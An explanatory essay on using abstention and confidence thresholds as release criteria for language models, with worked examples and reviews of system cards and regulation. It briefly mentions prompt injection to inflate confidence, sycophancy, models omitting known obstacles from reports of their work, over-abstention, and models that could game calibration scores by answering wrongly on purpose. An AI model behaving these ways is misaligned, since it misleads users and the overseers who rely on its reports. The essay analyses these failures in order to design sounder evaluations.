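# Abstention and Confidence Thresholds as Release Criteria for Language Models, and Their Robustness to Manipulation

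## What does it mean to release a model on its abstention and confidence?

A language model is a program that writes replies to prompts, using patterns learned from large amounts of text. Some of its replies are wrong, and a wrong reply can read as fluently as a right one. Developers therefore have reason to want models that sometimes decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, and to make release depend on it. Under such a rule, they release a model only after tests show that it is rarely wrong when it answers and that it declines when it would probably be wrong.

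A release rule has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because plain accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, scores an abstention the same as a mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it does not know. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and answering "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of test questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

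Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers medical questions for nurses, and tries it on 1,000 questions whose answers the company already knows. For each question the model drafts an answer and reports its confidence, meaning the probability, in words or numbers, that the draft is correct. The request for confidence can take many forms. In the experiments of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models saw a question with their own earlier answer and had to pick one of ten phrases, running from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Say that the medical assistant uses only four levels, and that grading its drafts gives these figures:

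| Reported confidence | Drafts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In this example, exactly 80% of the drafts with 80% confidence are right, and accuracy matches confidence at the other levels too. This match is called calibration, and no real model's is so exact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain it with weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Language models tend to be overconfident. A developer can then recalibrate the model's reports by fitting a correction on questions with known answers, so that a raw report of 95% might count as 70%.

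The company now chooses an answer threshold, t. The system should abstain when a draft's probability of being correct is below t. The nurse sees a draft only if the system's confidence in it reaches t, and otherwise sees "I don't know".

| Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 230 | 0 | 100% | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | 740 | 160 | 100 | 90% | 17.8% |
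| 0.75 | 620 | 80 | 300 | 70% | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 40% | 5.0% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. At a threshold of 0.75, it is (620 + 80) / 1,000, or 70%. The selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 80 / 700, or 11.4%. Each number means little without the other. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use the same two formulas in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and note that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective error rate, because there are no answers to divide by.

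*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. A system may refuse because the question has no answer or lacks necessary detail, because the model is too unsure, or because answering could do harm. Confidence thresholds deal with the model's uncertainty, and the survey warns that the other reasons are hard to express as confidence. If the medical assistant declines to state a lethal dose, its coverage drops by one question even though it may have been quite sure of the figure.

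### The break-even rule

Where should the threshold sit? The answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than silence. Let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If a draft has probability p of being correct, showing it has an expected payoff of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining has a payoff of zero, so the system should answer when this quantity is positive. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. Answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds the threshold, and the two are equal at p = t.

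A threshold of 0.75 thus corresponds to a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The formula also gives the threshold for a chosen penalty, so a hospital that thinks one wrong answer undoes the good of nine right ones has in effect chosen t = 0.9. The right penalty depends on the question, and Kalai and colleagues note that making up what an acronym stands for does less damage than making up an elevator's load limit.

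The medical assistant scores worse when its threshold doesn't match the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 and no threshold, it earns 770 − 3 × 230 = 80 points over the 1,000 questions. A threshold of 0.75 raises the total to 620 − 3 × 80 = 380, but a threshold of 0.9 lowers it to 320, because the system then withholds 300 drafts that were worth showing. If the true penalty is 9, however, the 0.75 threshold yields 620 − 9 × 80 = −100, which is worse than never answering, while the 0.9 threshold yields 200. A formula from Terven and colleagues explains why. They multiply all the scores by (1 − t), where t is the threshold that matches the penalty. This changes no decision, and the average score then equals coverage × (1 − selective error rate − t), which is positive only when the accuracy of the answers shown is higher than t. At the 0.75 threshold, 88.6% of the assistant's shown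 answers are right, which is above the 75% required when the penalty is 3 but below the 90% required when it is 9.

The reasoning is much older than language models. C. K. Chow described the optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. A machine that sorts printed characters, for instance, should leave an item unclassified when its most probable class is not probable enough. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, put Chow's rule in the form used here. An item is rejected whenever the largest probability is below t, which is determined by the relative losses from error and rejection. Chow's own threshold is 1 − t, the loss from a rejection on a scale where a correct decision has a loss of 0 and an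 error has a loss of 1. With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer, abstaining gives up 1 of the 4 points between right and wrong, so Chow's threshold is 0.25 and t is 0.75.

Chow also observed that as a system rejects more answers, it gives up more correct ones for each error it removes. In the medical example, withholding the 100 least confident drafts removes 70 errors and 30 right answers. Withholding the next 200 removes 80 errors and 120 right answers, and withholding the 300 after that removes 60 errors and 240 right answers. Moving the threshold trades coverage for safety along a fixed curve, and only better information about which drafts are wrong can improve that curve. Terven and colleagues achieved such an improvement with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on a set of trivia questions by replacing a calibrated confidence filter with a separately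 trained component that scores each draft. Mean coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the selective error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

Calibration does not guarantee a useful curve. An assistant that reported 77% confidence in every draft would be perfectly calibrated on the company's test, since 770 of the 1,000 drafts are right. But a threshold of 0.75 would let every draft through, including the 230 wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.9 would block them all.

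Chow's rule makes two assumptions that are doubtful in a medical setting. It gives every error the same penalty, though a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong abbreviation. It also requires the true probability p, which nobody observes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors. A language model's reported confidence is such an estimate. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) explicitly substitute it for p, so the model answers when its reported confidence is at least t. Scores for comparing models can use the same payoffs, but they also depend on the confidence the model reports.

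### The answer gate and the release gate

The answer gate applies the threshold to each reply. It runs for as long as the product is in use, perhaps thousands of times a day, and each mistake affects one reply. The gate can be separate software, as in the experiments of Terven and colleagues, where the user sees a draft only if its recalibrated probability of being correct exceeds the threshold. It can also be an instruction given with the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and stating the penalty for an error. The model then makes the comparison itself, so the gate is only as reliable as the model's compliance.

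Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" without an explicit threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that evaluating such a model gives one coverage and one error rate, whereas varying an external threshold gives a curve of coverage against error. A fair comparison of their errors therefore requires adjusting the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions.

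The release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that the model as a whole must satisfy once, before deployment. Its numerical requirement is the pass mark. The medical company might require a selective error rate of at most 12% and a coverage of at least 60%. With an answer threshold of 0.75, the assistant passes, with an error rate of 11.4% and a coverage of 70%. The same model fails with a threshold of 0.5 because it makes too many errors, and with a threshold of 0.9 because it answers too few questions.

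The release gate therefore has to test the model and its answer gate together. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) formally defines the system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that returns 1 to show it or 0 to abstain. Coverage and selective error rate are properties of the pair. A test result applies to the product only if the product keeps the same threshold, the same way of asking for confidence and the same recalibration. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5 a month after release because nurses complain about unhelpful replies, the 11.4% no longer applies to the system in use.

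A developer can also choose the threshold based on the error rate it is willing to accept. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses held-out questions to estimate the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold, and adds a margin for chance. It then selects the most permissive threshold that meets the target. The answer gate is therefore set by the same kind of measurement that the release gate relies on, so both depend on the quality of the confidence scores.

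### Where manipulation can enter

Both gates fail if the confidence changes but the accuracy of the drafts does not. If the medical assistant reported 80% instead of 60% on its 200 doubtful drafts, a gate at 0.75 would show all of them, and the number of wrong answers reaching nurses would double from 80 to 160. If it instead reported 60% on the 300 drafts that are actually 80% accurate, the gate would withhold 240 right answers along with 60 wrong ones. The selective error rate would then improve from 11.4% to 5%, so a pass mark that limited errors and ignored coverage would be easier to meet even though nurses would lose those 240 right answers.

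One way to manipulate a model's confidence is through the inputs the system receives after release. A user can type a prompt that pushes the model towards certainty, and a third party can plant text in a web page or document that the assistant reads, which is known as prompt injection. This benefits anyone who wants a particular reply to appear or disappear. The seller of a worthless supplement would want a false claim to clear the threshold, while a competitor or vandal might want the assistant to answer nothing. These attacks don't affect the release test, because the model has already passed it. It would take experiments to show whether they succeed in practice.

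A developer can also manipulate the result through its choices during testing. Wu and colleagues compared asking for confidence together with the answer, in a separate step afterwards, and as probabilities attached to a list of candidate answers. They found that the reliability of the reported figures depends on the method as well as on the model. If a company tries every method and submits the most flattering result, but its product uses a different method, the result does not describe the product.

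Grading also leaves room for manipulation. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions, in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Suppose 40 of the assistant's 80 wrong answers take this form. Counting them as abstentions cuts the selective error rate from 11.4% to 6.1% and lowers coverage by only four points. The developer can then release the assistant earlier, even though nurses still read the same wrong answers.

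Finally, training can distort the result even if nobody intends to deceive. Kalai and colleagues observe that evaluations inform which models developers deploy, and that developers in effect optimise the scores throughout development, through their choice of data, architectures and algorithms. A score that decides release becomes one of those they optimise. This can improve a model, which may pass by knowing more medicine or by reporting its confidence more truthfully. But a model can also pass by learning habits that suit the test. For example, a model that had learned to report 60% confidence on every question about children's doses would abstain on all of them at a threshold of 0.75, including the ones it could have answered correctly, which is over-abstention. The model would pass, and its developer might sincerely believe that it had become more careful.

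## Do developers already make releases depend on such measurements?

Developers measure how often their models make things up, and some publish the results. But there appears to be no public case of a company holding back a language model because it missed a numerical threshold for wrong answers or abstentions. The closest thing is a promise OpenAI made in May 2025.

The promise followed a failed launch in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described how it had reviewed the update before launch. Staff ran test sets on mathematics, coding and chat, spent time talking to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. They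 also ran safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch, but those mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, but had used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly".

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, even when trials with users looked good.

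This is weaker than a release gate, because it names no test, maximum error rate or minimum coverage. There was a decent reason for leaving it loose. In April, OpenAI released the update because the test sets and the user trial favoured it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A gate made only of pass marks would have led to the same mistake, unless one of them covered sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no deployment test at the time.

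Outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping a promise that contains no numbers. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks decide a release, and asked what the performance threshold for the April update had been. OpenAI does publish hallucination rates on its Safety Evaluations Hub. According to that page, as quoted by Tom's Guide, the company uses such results "as one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", a statement that doesn't specify how large a part.

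An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Differences this small could be chance, but a strict rule that no update may raise the measured hallucination rate would still have blocked the October version. OpenAI released that version in ChatGPT, which suggests it had no such rule.

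### What the system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, has a short section on hallucinations. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had Astra answer instead. It then counted how often Astra's replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

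The section sets no acceptable rate, and the test would be a poor basis for one. OpenAI chose conversations that were especially prone to hallucination, and it warns that error rates are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also favour the newer model. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the test included questions that Sol was already known to get wrong, but none selected for Astra's errors. Neither count records abstentions. A reply that declines to answer contains no factual error, so a model could improve on both counts by declining more often.

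Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card provides "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot estimate how much of a difference in results might be due to chance. In October, OpenAI kept the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users" in the addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra.

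Another test in the Astra card comes closer to abstention. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the models failed to disclose this in their final message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was more than ten times Astra's, but that ratio doesn't show whether Astra's own rate is low enough.

The card also illustrates the risk that any release gate could rely on incorrect scores. OpenAI published it on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. If release had depended on a HealthBench pass mark, OpenAI would have decided using the incorrect scores.

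*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the highlights of the system card OpenAI published for the two models in November 2026. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) less well, and before release OpenAI changed what they would refuse. The quoted highlights mention no such change for the omitted obstacles, and OpenAI released both models. It may have judged the problem too small to delay a launch, but without a pass mark there is no standard to check that judgement against.

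Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports abstentions separately from errors. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Whether that change is harmless depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose an update adds 20 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it falls by only 5 points. For the hospital that considers one error to undo nine right answers, it falls by 9 × 25 − 20 = 205. A developer could honestly describe such an update as roughly neutral while the hospital reasonably refused it.

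A model can have a low error figure partly because it often abstains. An earlier Anthropic model had the lowest share of incorrect answers on a multilingual factual test, at 12.1%, but it replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If all its other answers were correct, it answered 44.8% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong (12.1 / 44.8). That might be excellent on a hard test, but the 12.1% figure alone doesn't show how often the model was wrong when it answered.

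Google has tended to report accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining 27.9% could be wrong answers, abstentions or both, so the selective error rate could lie anywhere from zero to 27.9%. The company's newest models are even harder to assess from its own documents, because on November 23, 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the later Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon.

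### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The large developers do use thresholds when deciding how to release a model, but for a different purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts models by how much they could help with certain kinds of harm. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. Only Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement.

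These thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it is wrong, so a model that invents drug doses could be at the lowest level in every category of the framework. Crossing a threshold also has different consequences from missing a reliability pass mark, since OpenAI still released both GPT-6.2 models, with stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also dealt with severe harms, such as help in making biological weapons, and set no maximum rate of factual error.

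OpenAI has shown that it can make tests binding. Before it let its staff use Astra widely, it introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and it restricted deployment for an initial period. It also paused internal uses of the model that did not comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI could make releases depend on hallucination tests in the same way, but it has not published a criterion for doing so.

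### The AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate"

Independent testers publish the figures that look most like material for a pass mark. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models answer hard factual questions and may say that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. Leaving aside partly correct answers, which the firm also puts in the denominator, the formula is

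hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained).

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures whether the model guesses wrongly or abstains.

The version of the test matters when comparing figures. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced AA-Omniscience v1.1, for which it had removed questions that were public or had become too easy and added new ones. The first figure below comes from the firm's mid-November article on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the other three come from its October 28 article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

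| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort settings differ less than their names suggest, at least for Argon, because "high" was the highest setting available when Artificial Analysis first tested it in September.

The 59% in the first row means that for every 100 questions Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59. It is not the share of Astra's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many questions it got right. A model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 80 incorrectly, and abstained on 20, would have a hallucination rate of 80%, but only 8.2% of its answers would be wrong. If another model answered 300 correctly and 70 incorrectly, and abstained on 630, its hallucination rate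 would be 10%, but 18.9% of its answers would be wrong, so someone who relies on the answers would be better off with the first model.

The earlier medical assistant example shows how abstaining lowers the rate. The first four rows of this table use the same 1,000 drafts and answer thresholds as before. In the last row, the system ignores confidence and withholds half of the drafts at random.

| Rule for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Selective error rate |
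|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 770 | 230 | 0 | 100% | 23.0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 740 | 160 | 100 | 61.5% | 17.8% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 620 | 80 | 300 | 21.1% | 11.4% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Withhold half at random | 385 | 115 | 500 | 18.7% | 23.0% |

Random withholding cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 18.7%, which is lower than the rate at a threshold of 0.75. But nurses see half as many answers, and those answers are as unreliable as before. If the pass mark were set on the hallucination rate alone, a developer could therefore get closer to it by adding abstentions of any kind. Some real improvements, meanwhile, would not lower the rate. If the assistant never abstained and learned enough medicine to halve its errors, its hallucination rate would still be 100%.

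A low error rate can still be a real improvement. If two models get the same number of questions right, the one with the lower rate has given fewer wrong answers, which is what most users want. Kalai and colleagues used OpenAI's own figures to compare two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its error rate is lower almost entirely because it abstains more, since it didn't answer more questions correctly. But its accuracy was only two points lower while its error rate was 49 points lower, so it abstained mostly on questions that it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it abstained as often, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%.

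A release rule based on "hallucination rate" needs to define the term, because different definitions give different figures for the same model. Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% for the newer of these two models. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus abstentions, which gives 26 / (26 + 52), or 33%. The selective error rate, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 26 / (26 + 22), or 54%. If a rule required "a hallucination rate below 30%", the model would pass under Kalai and colleagues' definition and fail under Artificial Analysis's.

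The hallucination rate of Google's Carbon is nearly three times that of Google's Argon, but Carbon had the top overall score on AA-Omniscience when Artificial Analysis tested it. Carbon guesses wrongly more often when it lacks the right answer, so it must have made up for this by getting more questions right. If a developer limited the hallucination rate to 10%, Argon would pass and Carbon would narrowly fail, despite its greater accuracy. Artificial Analysis's composite index instead favors accuracy, giving it a weight of 10% on this test and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%.

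### Rules from outside the AI companies

European law comes closer than any company's policy to requiring a release gate, though only for some products. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention abstention. A company could in principle declare a selective error rate without the corresponding coverage, unless a regulator or a technical standard prohibits this.

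Article 9 of the same law makes this resemble a release gate by requiring providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers must set the thresholds in advance, but they choose them themselves. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because people ask it important questions, so most of the models discussed above would fall outside both articles unless someone built them into a high-risk product.

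Medical regulators have used fixed pass marks for AI for years. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, with two pass marks set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The system scored 87.2% and 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018.

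The minimums for sensitivity and specificity guard against opposite ways of cheating. A system that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and one that cleared every patient would have the reverse. IDx-DR can also abstain, returning no diagnosis when the photographs are too poor. A system could use this option to improve its scores by rejecting difficult eyes, so the trial also reported how often IDx-DR produced a result. It did so for 96.1% of the patients whom human experts could grade. This figure serves as a measure of coverage, and it is high enough that IDx-DR is unlikely to have met the minimums by avoiding hard cases.

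Even IDx-DR only narrowly met the sensitivity threshold. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity might be below the threshold. IDx-DR was also easier to test than a language model would be, because it answers one question, with two possible diagnoses, about a kind of patient that the researchers could recruit. The developer of a general assistant would first have to decide which of the countless questions people might ask belong in the test.

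## Which score should decide whether a model passes?

A developer that releases whichever model has the highest accuracy will tend to release the one that guesses most. Kalai and colleagues prove that any test with right-or-wrong grading favors guessing over abstaining. An abstention always scores 0 and a guess scores 0 or 1, so a guess never scores lower, and its expected score is higher whenever it has any chance of being right. Accuracy is the score for an answer threshold of zero, so it suits only someone who does not mind errors at all.

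Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But its grading instructions suggest only 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user, compared with 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

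They also ran their own test of the two small OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The payoff uses a threshold of 0.5, where an error subtracts 1 point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error rate | Payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 78.9% | −0.56 |
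| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 56.5% | −0.05 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right, so o4-mini's lead didn't come from being able to answer more questions correctly. At this penalty, though, a system that never answered would have outscored both models.

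Judging a model by accuracy can also lead a developer to reject an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had four larger models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%, while the share answered wrongly fell from about 44% to 14%. A release rule that forbade any loss of accuracy would have blocked this change.

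### What the other scores measure

The alternatives account for the model's confidence. To compare them, suppose the medical company has three versions of its assistant. All three write the same 1,000 drafts, 770 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they report.

- The calibrated version reports 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% on the four groups of drafts, as before, and these figures match its accuracy.
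- The flat version reports 77% on every draft, which is calibrated but, as shown earlier, useless to an answer gate.
- The inflated version reports 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% on the same four groups, so it ranks the drafts correctly but is too sure of all of them.

| Score | Calibrated | Flat | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error rate at 70% coverage | 11.4% | 23.0% | 11.4% |
| Payoff at threshold 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
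| Payoff at threshold 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| AURC | 0.097 | 0.230 | 0.097 |
| Brier score | 0.136 | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| Log loss | 0.425 | 0.539 | 0.604 |

Higher is better for the payoffs, and lower is better for everything else. The figures are calculated as if the company puts drafts with equal confidence in random order.

To find the selective error rate at a fixed coverage, the company withholds the least confident drafts until, say, 70% remain, then divides the number of wrong answers among the remaining drafts by the number of drafts remaining. No version can improve this figure by answering fewer questions. But the inflated version matches the calibrated one only if the company raises the inflated version's answer threshold from 0.75 to 0.95. At 0.75, nurses would see all 230 errors.

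The payoff at a fixed answer threshold t is

(right − wrong × t/(1 − t)) / N,

where N is the number of questions and "right" and "wrong" count only the drafts shown. This measures what the product's users gain or lose, but only at that threshold. At 0.75 the flat and inflated versions score the same, because each shows every draft. At 0.9 the inflated version still shows 900 drafts, 160 of them wrong.

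Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of answers in each. The flat version gets a perfect ECE despite its useless confidence. Kalai and colleagues give two starker cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has an ECE of zero, while a model that is always right and always reports 0% has the worst possible ECE, 100%.

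ECE also depends on how the tester groups answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives two right answers at 90% confidence, one wrong answer at 99% and one wrong answer at 1%, and the tester uses ten groups of equal width. If the answers at 90% go in the top group, the ECE is 0.20. If they go in the group below, the ECE is 0.30.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages the selective error rate over every level of coverage. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates

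AURC = (1/N) × Σ (wrong answers among the top k) / k,

with k running from 1 to N. It exposes the flat version, which ranks its drafts no better than chance. But it depends only on the order of the answers, so the inflated version gets the same AURC as the calibrated one.

The Brier score and log loss use the confidence in each answer directly. Let s be the reported confidence, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

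Brier score = average of (s − Z)²

Log loss = average of −[Z ln s + (1 − Z) ln(1 − s)].

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, so a model gets the best expected result by reporting its true probability of being correct. Both rank the calibrated version first. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 100% confidence adds 1 to the sum that is averaged to give the Brier score, but it makes log loss infinite.

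These scores are weak as release criteria because they don't reward a model for answering correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model trained on either score alone can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If it is 50% sure of an answer and reports that, its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it writes nonsense and reports nearly 0% confidence, its score is close to 0, the best possible.

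An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, instead measure abstention against an earlier version of the model. They separate the questions that the earlier version answered correctly from those it got wrong. Their score rises when the new version still answers the first set correctly and abstains on the second. This works for checking whether abstention training has damaged a model, but it suits a release gate less well because the score does not account for questions that the new version has learned to answer.

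### Deriving BAS

Wu and colleagues calculate the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) by averaging the answer gate's payoff over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Under this payoff, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already described training a model with the same payoff and thresholds drawn at random from that range.

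Take a single draft with reported confidence s. The system shows it at every threshold up to s and withholds it at every higher one, where the payoff is zero. Only thresholds from 0 to s therefore contribute to the average. If the draft is right, it earns 1 point at each of them:

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s.

If it is wrong, it loses t/(1 − t) at each of them. Because t/(1 − t) equals 1/(1 − t) − 1, the total is

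−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

BAS is the average of these values over all the questions in the test. It cannot exceed 1 and has no lower limit.

| Reported confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

To see why honesty gives the best result, let p be the true probability that the draft is right. Its expected score is

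p × s + (1 − p) × [s + ln(1 − s)] = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

The slope of this expression with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s). It is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the expected score peaks at s = p.

For a draft with an 80% chance of being right, overstating confidence by 15 points lowers the expected score more than three times as much as understating it by 15 points. An honest report of 80% has an expected score of 0.478, compared with 0.440 for a report of 65% and 0.351 for a report of 95%.

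BAS also rewards knowledge, which the Brier score and log loss do not. With honest reporting, the expected score is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises with p from 0 when the model is sure to be wrong to 1 when it is sure to be right. A model therefore can't gain by answering badly on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove this for a family of scores that includes the BAS formula, which they call "Brier-Log Hybrid". They also found that models trained on such asymmetric formulas tend to be biased in the same direction as the formula, which for BAS is towards underconfidence.

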